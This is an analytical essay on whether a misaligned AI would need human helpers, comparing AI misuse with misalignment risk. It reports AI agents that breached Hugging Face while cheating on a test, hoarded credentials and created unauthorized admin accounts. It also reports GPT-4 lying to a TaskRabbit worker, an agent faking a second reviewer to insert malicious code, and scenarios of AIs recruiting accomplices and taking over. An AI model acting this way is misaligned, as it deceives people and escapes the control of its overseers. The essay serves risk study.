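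Laws written for human attackers fit this case poorly. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, noted that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. An American draft bill dated 13 July would require developers to report serious AI incidents only if they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. That wording would apparently exclude the Hugging Face breach.

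### Compared with deliberate attacks

Few of the year's deliberate attacks are known to have involved close to 700 agents working together, but the breach was narrower than many of them and probably did less harm. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face and misused a few accounts elsewhere, whereas one hacktivist breached at least 14 organizations and published people's personal data. The agents copied some private test data into public datasets, but there is no sign that they tried to sell anything or extort anyone.

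Hugging Face had also suffered a deliberate attack two months earlier, when someone uploaded a fake OpenAI privacy tool that stole passwords and cryptocurrency details. *Fake OpenAI Model Spreads Infostealer on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the tool was downloaded 244,000 times in 18 hours, though it may have infected far fewer computers. The harm an attack does depends heavily on what the attacker wants. This fairly simple trick by people who wanted to steal may have hurt more individuals than an intrusion by hundreds of capable agents that were not trying to steal.

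### Capability and the pursuit of power

A single incident can show that misaligned behaviour is more dangerous in a more skilled model. AI systems have cheated on tests for years, mostly without hurting anyone. These agents were also trying to cheat on a test, but they were good enough at hacking to break into another company while doing so.

The breach can't show whether misalignment becomes more or less common as models improve. Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that recent leading models cheat, lie and scheme far more than earlier ones. But of Anthropic's three models, only the newest stopped, though Anthropic warns against reading much into three different incidents. It is therefore still unclear whether the total risk rises with capability.

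The breach is also weak evidence about whether an AI would try to gain lasting power. PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the access didn't help with its test. Some of the remaining agents waited or reported the problem to the others when Hugging Face cancelled their credentials. An AI that wanted permanent control would presumably have tried much harder to stay hidden and keep its access.

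The breach gives some support to a weaker version of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that power and resources help with almost any goal. Of the 100 agents in the analysis of motives, 66 showed a broader interest in credentials or shared computer systems. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped thinking about their own tasks and were gathering access that might be useful to the group. It also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created on its own systems. So even the pursuit of a test score led agents to collect more access than they immediately needed. The independent investigation did not examine whether they would have done something much more harmful in other circumstances.

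## Whether a misaligned AI also needs people, and could hire or persuade them

The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked entirely online, but they ran on computers that people had built and kept powered. An AI trying to do physical harm would need people for much more than that. This dependence on people is an objection to premise 4 of the argument from human limits, which holds that a misaligned AI doesn't need the human work that attackers lack. If it does need that work, human limits cap the risk from misalignment as well as from misuse.

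### What an AI can't do for itself

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general version of the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep growing indefinitely but don't think power has to grow with it, because people can control what an AI can access. An operator can give each system only the access its task requires, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something looks wrong. The Hugging Face agents are some evidence against this view, since they took access that nobody had given them, though only to computers.

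The objection that AI needs people for physical work is clearest in a January 2026 post by Cotra, who considers what AI systems would need to keep multiplying if everyone suddenly died. They would have to run and repair power stations and replace worn-out chips. Eventually they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch new chips and build the buildings that hold them. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them.

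Lee adds that much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, as it is in biology. Suppose everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, and his team examined how an AI might cause human extinction. They thought it would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that could do it, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without them. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive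 the species. An AI would therefore have to keep hunting down survivors after society had begun to collapse, without people to maintain its machines. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had already taken control would have no reason to hurry.

An AI's physical dependence on people is a good reason to doubt that it could kill everyone soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could cause a smaller catastrophe. The deaths of several million people would not shut down the world's power stations. An AI also doesn't have to recruit the people who run them, because they already work for wages and would probably continue if they didn't know an AI was misusing the electricity. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

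### Allies, servers and property

Holden Karnofsky answers the objection that AIs have no bodies in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AIs have roughly human skills and, for whatever reason, work together against humanity. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The copies could earn money and recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises to treat them well after a takeover. These allies would rent servers and buy property for the AIs. Because people would officially own everything, the authorities might struggle to notice the danger.

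Karnofsky compares these AIs to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. The comparison is a good argument that having no body is not an absolute barrier, but it doesn't establish how easily the AIs could find allies, which is partly an empirical question.

### The worker who asked if GPT-4 was a robot

The best-known early case is from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4. To get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. According to Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), the worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should hide that it was one and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that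 it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

In the Alignment Research Center's test, GPT-4 had substantial help recruiting a person, although people often cite the test as proof that an AI can do this by itself. The Center's own record shows that the testers instructed GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account for this. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical account of the test, adds that they supplied a debit card with $250 on it. The testers also prompted the model to reason out loud.

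The test showed that a model might deceive a worker to finish a task, since nobody told GPT-4 to lie. But the model didn't have to come up with the plan or obtain money and an identity, and the job was quick and looked harmless. The worker's question shows that even a small request can arouse suspicion if it is odd.

### Agents that hire people

AI agents can hire people through RentAHuman, a service designed for them. Two software engineers built it in a day and a half and launched it on 1 February 2026, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Workers list their skills and rates, agents search the list and post jobs, and the site pays in cryptocurrency. Within two weeks it reported 539,000 registered workers.

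*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job adverts that were public on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them, about a third, and the true share could be higher because programs can also post through the ordinary website. One account posted 20 adverts, typically 28 seconds apart. A person may still have decided what these programs should ask for.

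Some of the jobs required hands or a physical presence. One job, from an agent called Clawdia, was to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account, named Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with location data. An automated system hired people to phone a public library and send their answers back to a computer. The median pay was $25 per worker. At that rate, hiring 100 people for small jobs would cost $2,500.

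Adverts drew a median of 29 applications each, but few applicants were hired. The 303 adverts offered 12,049 places, because one advert can seek hundreds of workers. Workers had filled 0.8% of the places by one of the paper's counts, and about 2.4% by another. The site listed 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those had no record of anyone being hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to pick up a parcel that attracted 30 applicants but had still not been done.

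These figures come from the site's first weeks, when many users were probably just curious. The company has since told the start-up investor Y Combinator that its workers collect data for AI and robotics firms and that it is helping with an experiment in which an AI manages a laundromat. It didn't say how many jobs people have finished or how often the agents needed help.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that AI agents could commit physical crimes through workers hired in this way. Nothing in the RentAHuman data suggests that an agent has done so on its own initiative. The site shows that an AI with money can quickly find willing people, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI can manage them through a long project. The agents behind these adverts often failed even to choose one of 30 applicants and get a parcel collected.

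### How persuasive AI is

An AI that can't pay people might talk them into helping. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, with four experiments involving 6,923 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, had a text conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human.

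The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, they moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved it by about 13.

Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Conversations with more factual claims also changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate.

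In the last experiment, which used real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The people in these experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to such a conversation. They recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks, some participants' chatbots began arguing against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the argument fit naturally into the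 conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

The open conversation moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by one point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true effect on this question could be zero. A more sensitive scale based on three questions detected a small effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

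The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of its conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features that steered users towards economics. But even the users who received its arguments seem to have moved only about a fifth as much as people in the open conversation, so rarity doesn't fully explain the weaker effect. Compared with other users, those with the covert chatbot rated theirs as more biased and were less willing to recommend it, but trusted it about as much.

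A misaligned AI that tried to win over the public by slipping hints into ordinary chats would probably run into the same difficulties. If it argued more often or more forcefully, its developer would be more likely to notice. Recruiting a few helpers is different because the AI could pick promising people and talk with each at length.

### From a changed mind to an accomplice

People lose nothing when their opinion shifts by 13 points, but an accomplice has to do something, often at personal risk, and keep quiet about it for as long as the project lasts.

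Changing people's opinions is different from getting them to act, even when the action is easy. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on conversations about real petitions between AI models and nearly 15,000 British adults. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and methods that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Giving people information was the most effective way to change their opinions but the least effective way to change their behaviour.

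The effects also fade. The team that compared AI with debaters contacted participants again, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations, and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. An AI could keep talking to an accomplice to prevent this, but the studies didn't test repeated conversations of that kind.

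Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that earlier tests asked people for little or nothing, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway. The newer experiments don't refute the prediction, because a £1 donation is an even smaller sacrifice.

Still, the prediction gives limited reassurance. Trained humans, such as romance scammers, already persuade people to hand over their savings, and an AI that was equally good could do the same to many more people at once. The scammers' victims don't realize they are acting against their interests, because they have been deceived. Likewise, a misaligned AI could probably deceive a courier about a parcel more easily than it could convert him to its cause.

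A misaligned AI might also find people who need little persuading. In the petition study, AI changed behaviour mainly among people who already supported the cause. Some people may want an AI to take over, or may hate the government or company it is targeting, and would need only encouragement and instructions.

But looking for such people is risky. Suppose an AI approaches a million strangers with a thinly disguised criminal proposal, one in 50,000 agrees to help, and one in 1,000 reports it. The AI would gain 20 helpers but be reported 1,000 times. A political campaign can ignore people who say no, but someone recruiting for a crime can't, because those people might report it. The average effect in a persuasion experiment is therefore a poor guide to how many accomplices an AI could safely gain.

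### Robots as a substitute for hands

An AI with enough robots would not need to recruit anyone. In the debate with Lee, Cotra estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots are made each year. She agrees that they aren't very useful yet, but thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful.

Lee thinks robots' bodies are a problem too. Robots can dance, which is mostly a matter of physics, but they struggle to pick something up without crushing it. They also use a lot of energy and wear out. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a failed elbow motor can't replace a worker whose body heals itself and lasts for decades. His example is Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They already worked well six years before the debate,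 and he thought then that they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't.

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of this within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

The number of robots matters as well as their quality. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled production every year, and none of the robots broke, there would be about 20 million after ten more years and over 100 million only in the 13th. Twenty million is roughly in line with the tens of millions of people that Cotra thinks AI needs now, so her forecast requires very fast growth but isn't absurd. She also allows that a much more intelligent AI could skip ordinary robots and design tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do. Lee thinks such a technology might take decades to develop.

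AI may need far fewer people long before it can do without them entirely. Cotra imagines unskilled workers wearing head cameras and taking directions from an AI through earpieces. She thinks a few thousand people might be enough to support an AI civilization that also had millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be much higher, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. A mine in Chile that needs a person for only 1% of the work still needs someone on site.

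The disagreement over how many people an AI would need matters for the argument from human limits. If AI depends on tens of millions of people, it can't secretly recruit or coerce them, and a general refusal to work would stop it. Cotra points out that if it depends on only a few thousand, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be decisive.

### Betrayal, detection and coordination

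A misaligned AI that hires helpers faces some of the same limits as human criminals, including the risk of betrayal. If each helper independently has a 2% chance of reporting the project to the police, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 200 helpers, it is about 98%.

An AI could lower the risk by telling its helpers very little. RentAHuman's workers see only the description of their own task, and nearly all the adverts there, including those posted by software, labelled the poster as human. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how one worker could create accounts and another could use them without either knowing about the other. Similar secrecy left Aum Shinrikyo's few leaders with too much to do, but an AI could assign a separate copy of itself to every helper.

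Some tasks are hard to disguise, however. A courier may not care what is in a parcel, but a trained biologist would probably recognize a dangerous organism, and a seller of synthetic DNA may screen the order. An AI could use untrained people instead, but they may lack the necessary skill. Most of the novices in the Active Site trial failed at harmless laboratory tasks even with AI advice.

Supervising helpers would also be difficult. An employer who can't visit the site has to rely on photographs, messages and other workers to find out whether someone has done the job. A helper might do it badly, or take the money and lie. An AI could pay two people for the same task and compare their results, but each extra helper is another person who might tell others about the work.

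Marketplaces can also catch crude attempts. Mehta and Deshkumar applied seven simple rules to the adverts, such as looking for requests to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 adverts, with only one false alarm. A capable AI could word its adverts more carefully, so this result is best read as a sign of how little the site was checking.

The threat of prison still deters helpers who know they are committing a crime, even though it can't deter the AI. Catching a helper might also lead investigators to the AI. Its developer could then shut down every copy still on the company's own computers, whereas arresting one criminal doesn't stop the others.

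### The same helpers for a human attacker

A person who wants to do harm can hire through the same services, and most evidence of abuse so far involves human users. Mehta and Deshkumar found clear signs of malicious human users on RentAHuman but only suggestive evidence of agents acting in ways their owners hadn't approved. One poster offered $12 to $15 for each email and phone account a worker opened, with up to 100 openings. Another offered $60 an hour for a software engineer to impersonate someone in job interviews and daily meetings. The dating-app studio that used Claude to chat with its customers also paid gig workers to make the video calls.

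AI agents could reduce the attention that such hiring takes. A criminal with 50 helpers would normally have to brief them, answer their questions and check their work, but an AI agent could do most of this for him. He would still face the same risk of betrayal as a misaligned AI would, and unlike the AI, he could go to prison.

In other ways, a person misusing an AI starts with an advantage. He can do physical work himself, and he usually has a legal identity, a bank account and perhaps friends who already trust him. GPT-4 had an account and money only because its testers supplied them, and one of the Claude models that attacked real companies by mistake in 2026 couldn't get the money to buy a phone number. For an attack that needs only a little physical work, a person with an obedient AI is therefore better placed than a misaligned AI that has to obtain all of this in secret.

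A misaligned AI could find it easier to get people's help as companies give AI systems budgets and staff. The workers in an AI-managed laundromat take instructions from the AI because that is their job. A misaligned AI in charge of a factory or laboratory would have the same authority, and could ask its staff to do something harmful as part of their normal work. A human manager can abuse this authority too, but copies of one AI could run thousands of workplaces, far more than one person can.

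## What experts, forecasters and AI companies judge

The argument from human limits ends by comparing misuse risk with misalignment risk. No trial or incident can measure both on one scale, so experts and AI companies compare them using judgment. Neither a large expert survey from late 2025 nor Anthropic's current ratings put misalignment clearly ahead. The surveyed experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe AI risks, and Anthropic rates both misalignment and the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons as "low".

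### A panel of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. Over three rounds, 272 experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm of various sizes between 2025 and 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were, and then if they took practical precautions.

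Experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe AI risks, along with dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, concentration of power and false information. AI systems that pursue unintended goals did not make the top five. Even with precautions, the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, so most of them probably don't think human limits keep misuse small.

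The categories overlap, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears that the experts worried more about misuse. They gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4). This category covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or an accident. An expert who mainly feared misaligned AI could have counted that risk here, and the 21.5% estimate doesn't show how many did.

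The definition of a catastrophe is also broad, covering either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. At the earlier estimate of $64 billion a year for scams and illegal gambling, criminals would pass the financial threshold in under two years. An expert could therefore rate cyberattacks as likely to be catastrophic because many ordinary thefts add up, while believing that no terrorist will manage a biological attack.

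The ranking deserves more weight than the percentages. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no precautions are taken. If those 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Overlap between the risks lowers that figure, but nobody knows by how much. The percentages are also averages. If a fifth of the panel said 80% and everyone else said 5%, the average would be 20%, an estimate nobody gave. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

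The five-year horizon is the bigger problem here, because the argument from human limits is about how the risks grow as AI improves, not which is larger by 2030. The panel also answered before the Hugging Face breach, which provided the best evidence on what misaligned agents can do without people.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Rankings don't show the reasoning behind them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to identify such reasoning in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features scientists and technology executives. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal claims and value judgments. Two people checked the results for 30 speakers.

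The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers and found that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The disagreement came mostly from forecasts and claims about causes, and much less from values. Premise 3 of the argument from human limits, that AI won't relieve attackers' shortages, is a forecast about AI's effects, so evidence should in principle be able to settle it.

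In the paper's longest example, however, neither side relies on that premise. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the dangers of rogue superintelligence, biological weapons and AI persuasion overstated, partly because defenders will have AI too. He expects personal assistants to block manipulative messages as a spam filter does, and new techniques to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that nobody can keep a self-modifying superintelligence safe forever, and that humanity gets no second chance after a failure. LeCun treats misuse and misalignment as manageable for much the same reasons, which concern defence rather than attackers' lack of skill or helpers.

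Some guests may still hold a view about human limits without stating it, and Koçak and colleagues don't claim to have found people's private reasons. About three quarters of the conclusions in the interviews rested on at least one unstated premise, which the language models had to infer. Also, one host chose the guests, and those who made more points about AI risk count for more.

### Anthropic's two risk reports

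Anthropic publishes its own ratings of the catastrophic risks from its models. The first set appeared in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in February and the second in August.

| Risk | February 2026 | August 2026 | What changed the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low | Unauthorized attacks by models during hacking tests |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low | The discovery that some filters had been off for 11 months |
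| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No change |

The February report describes these risks in a way that resembles the argument from human limits. It defines the weapons risks by the attackers' resources and expertise, and the misalignment risk by how much the AI does alone. The attackers are individuals or small groups with limited resources for known weapons, and better-resourced teams, perhaps with experts, for new ones. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything the models did, but "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, with the likelihood also depending on the models' goals and on monitoring.

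But changes in human limits didn't cause either increase. Anthropic attributes the higher misalignment rating to greater uncertainty after "recent incident disclosures". These included the break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July and an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute. In both cases, the models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

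*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on a cybersecurity blog, describes the British incident in more detail. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and ran one challenge 122 times in late July. Agents attacked real targets in ten of the runs, taking 19 actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. In the most serious, the agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, using a second account it controlled to make it look as though somebody else had approved the change. Projects often rely on a second person's review to stop such changes, and the agent faked that review without recruiting anyone.

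Anthropic had rated Claude Opus 5's alignment risk "very low", partly because the model showed no new worrying behaviour. It later raised the rating as a precaution, though it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". So the change reflects a loss of confidence more than a measured increase in danger.

The higher rating for known weapons came from a failed safeguard. Anthropic pays outside firms to supply people who give feedback on its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 of these people used the models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that left the filters off also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged. When Anthropic later searched the stored conversations, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

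Anthropic reasoned that useful help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations. This argument relies on a human limit, since the user would have to keep working at it. But the episode is a poor test of how many people would misuse an unfiltered model, because the contractors may not have known that the filters were off. The group was also small for such a test. If one person in 10,000 had wanted to make a weapon, as in the invented population used earlier, it would have included only about five such people.

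Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called the filter failure the most serious thing in the document. The failure also weakens Anthropic's February rating of the risk from known weapons as "very low", because the filters were still off for these users and the company didn't know. Anthropic has since revised that rating to "low".

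### Two risks both called "low"

The two risks may differ in size even though their labels match. Each rating covers the risk that remains after safeguards, so a low rating for weapons could mean that attackers lack skill, that the filters work, or both. The argument from human limits depends on attackers lacking skill. The two ratings may also use different scales. In February, Anthropic measured sabotage partly by how much it would raise the chance of some later catastrophe. By that measure, sabotage that raised the chance from 2% to 3% would count as half as bad as the original 2% risk, even if it harmed nobody at the time.

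The comparison also leaves out cyberattacks, the kind of misuse where AI has eased human limits most, because Anthropic's report doesn't rate them separately. The report rates only misuse involving chemical and biological weapons, where physical limits still hold attackers back. A rating for all misuse might well be higher.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi is inclined to call the misalignment risk "medium", but notes that "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. He objects that Anthropic lists eight ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe, argues that each is unlikely or manageable, and then treats the list as nearly complete. He also points out that much of the damage from the Hugging Face breach was incidental, whereas Anthropic's analysis focuses on harm that a model intends.

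Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, because a high rating would make it harder to justify releasing its models. In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, AI governance researchers welcome the reports but note that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Outside review can help, as when METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February claim that the risk from its models automating research was very low. Still, Anthropic's disclosures were embarrassing and it could have kept many of them quiet, which is some reason to trust its account of the incidents more than the labels it gives them.

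### When the agent obeys an attacker

Respondents can agree about a danger but classify it differently. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network because a criminal told it to, that is misuse as defined here, and the agent has done what its user wanted. But Anthropic's August report counts a model's processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical or illegal, among other grounds. By that definition, the attack could involve both misuse and misalignment. Anthropic already tests for cooperation with human misuse as part of its alignment assessment, and found that Claude Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

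The same capability can also raise concerns about either misuse or misalignment. Discussion of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill focused on what criminals might do with it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, urge policymakers to ask instead what such a model might do by itself when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfect restrictions. The Hugging Face breach three months later suggests this was a good question. People answering a survey about "AI hacking" could have had either risk in mind.

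Expert judgments are also less independent than their number suggests. Tkeshelashvili also co-authored the Delphi study, as did Stephen Casper and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both commented on the Hugging Face breach. People in the same field read the same reports and pick up each other's assumptions. If they all overestimate how much a novice can do with AI, asking 272 of them won't correct the error.

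### A chain of smaller disasters

Boaz Barak's essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is one person's review of bad outcomes. Besides misuse and misalignment, it considers the concentration of power among a few people and a global shift towards authoritarian countries. Barak guesses that a bad outcome would have many causes, which would make it hard to rank the risks separately.

He illustrates it with a story. Job losses turn the public against AI, and then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and restricts new models to AI companies and national security agencies. Misaligned models inside those organizations act in the outside world without permission, which reveals how powerful they have become. China starts its own secret programme, and eventually one country decides to strike while it has a temporary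 lead.

Human limits cap the damage from the terrorist attack in this story, but the attack still helps cause a war. If Barak is right, limits on the direct damage from misuse would not limit how much misuse could contribute to a catastrophe. He gives no probabilities, and a story with this many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as told. It is better read as an example of how the risks could make each other worse.

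### How earlier forecasts turned out

Saeri and colleagues note that few earlier surveys had systematically compared different AI risks. In one survey they cite, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at roughly 3%. That figure covers AI as a whole. Greenblatt's personal estimates cover AI takeover but not misuse. One essay mentioned earlier estimates loss of control separately but combines misuse with all other AGI-related causes.

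Forecasts about the individual limits are easier to check, and three of those already mentioned were wrong. Forecasters overestimated how well novices with AI would do in the Active Site trial, and an American commission expected a biological attack by 2013 that did not happen. Cotra, however, underestimated how quickly AI agents would improve at long software tasks.

The errors about biology may have made human limits look weaker than they were, while Cotra's error made autonomous AI look further off. But three forecasts are too few to establish a general bias, and the Active Site result came from models that are now outdated.

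### Asking about human limits directly

This evidence doesn't settle whether human limits explain how experts rank the risks. The Delphi panel rated likelihood, severity, vulnerability, responsibility and overall concern, but not the effect of attackers' limits. Some experts may have mentioned that effect in their written reasons. The podcast guests were answering an interviewer who had no reason to frame the question around human limits.

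Anthropic comes closest to answering it. In its September assessment, the company called rare expert talent "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons". In May, it had revised its threshold for such weapons to depend on whether a model can substitute for that expertise. Anthropic therefore accepts that human skill limits this kind of misuse today, but it is watching for when AI removes the limit. This supports premises 1 and 2 of the argument, though the company thinks premise 3 could become false.

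A survey could separate these beliefs by asking each expert for two estimates of the chance of a catastrophic attack by 2035, one for the world they expect and one for a world in which AI supplies all the skill and attention an attacker needs. An expert who answered 2% and 20% would believe that attackers' limited skill and attention prevent most attacks, while one who answered 2% both times would think something else keeps the risk low, such as the difficulty of getting materials or the small number of people who want to kill on that scale.
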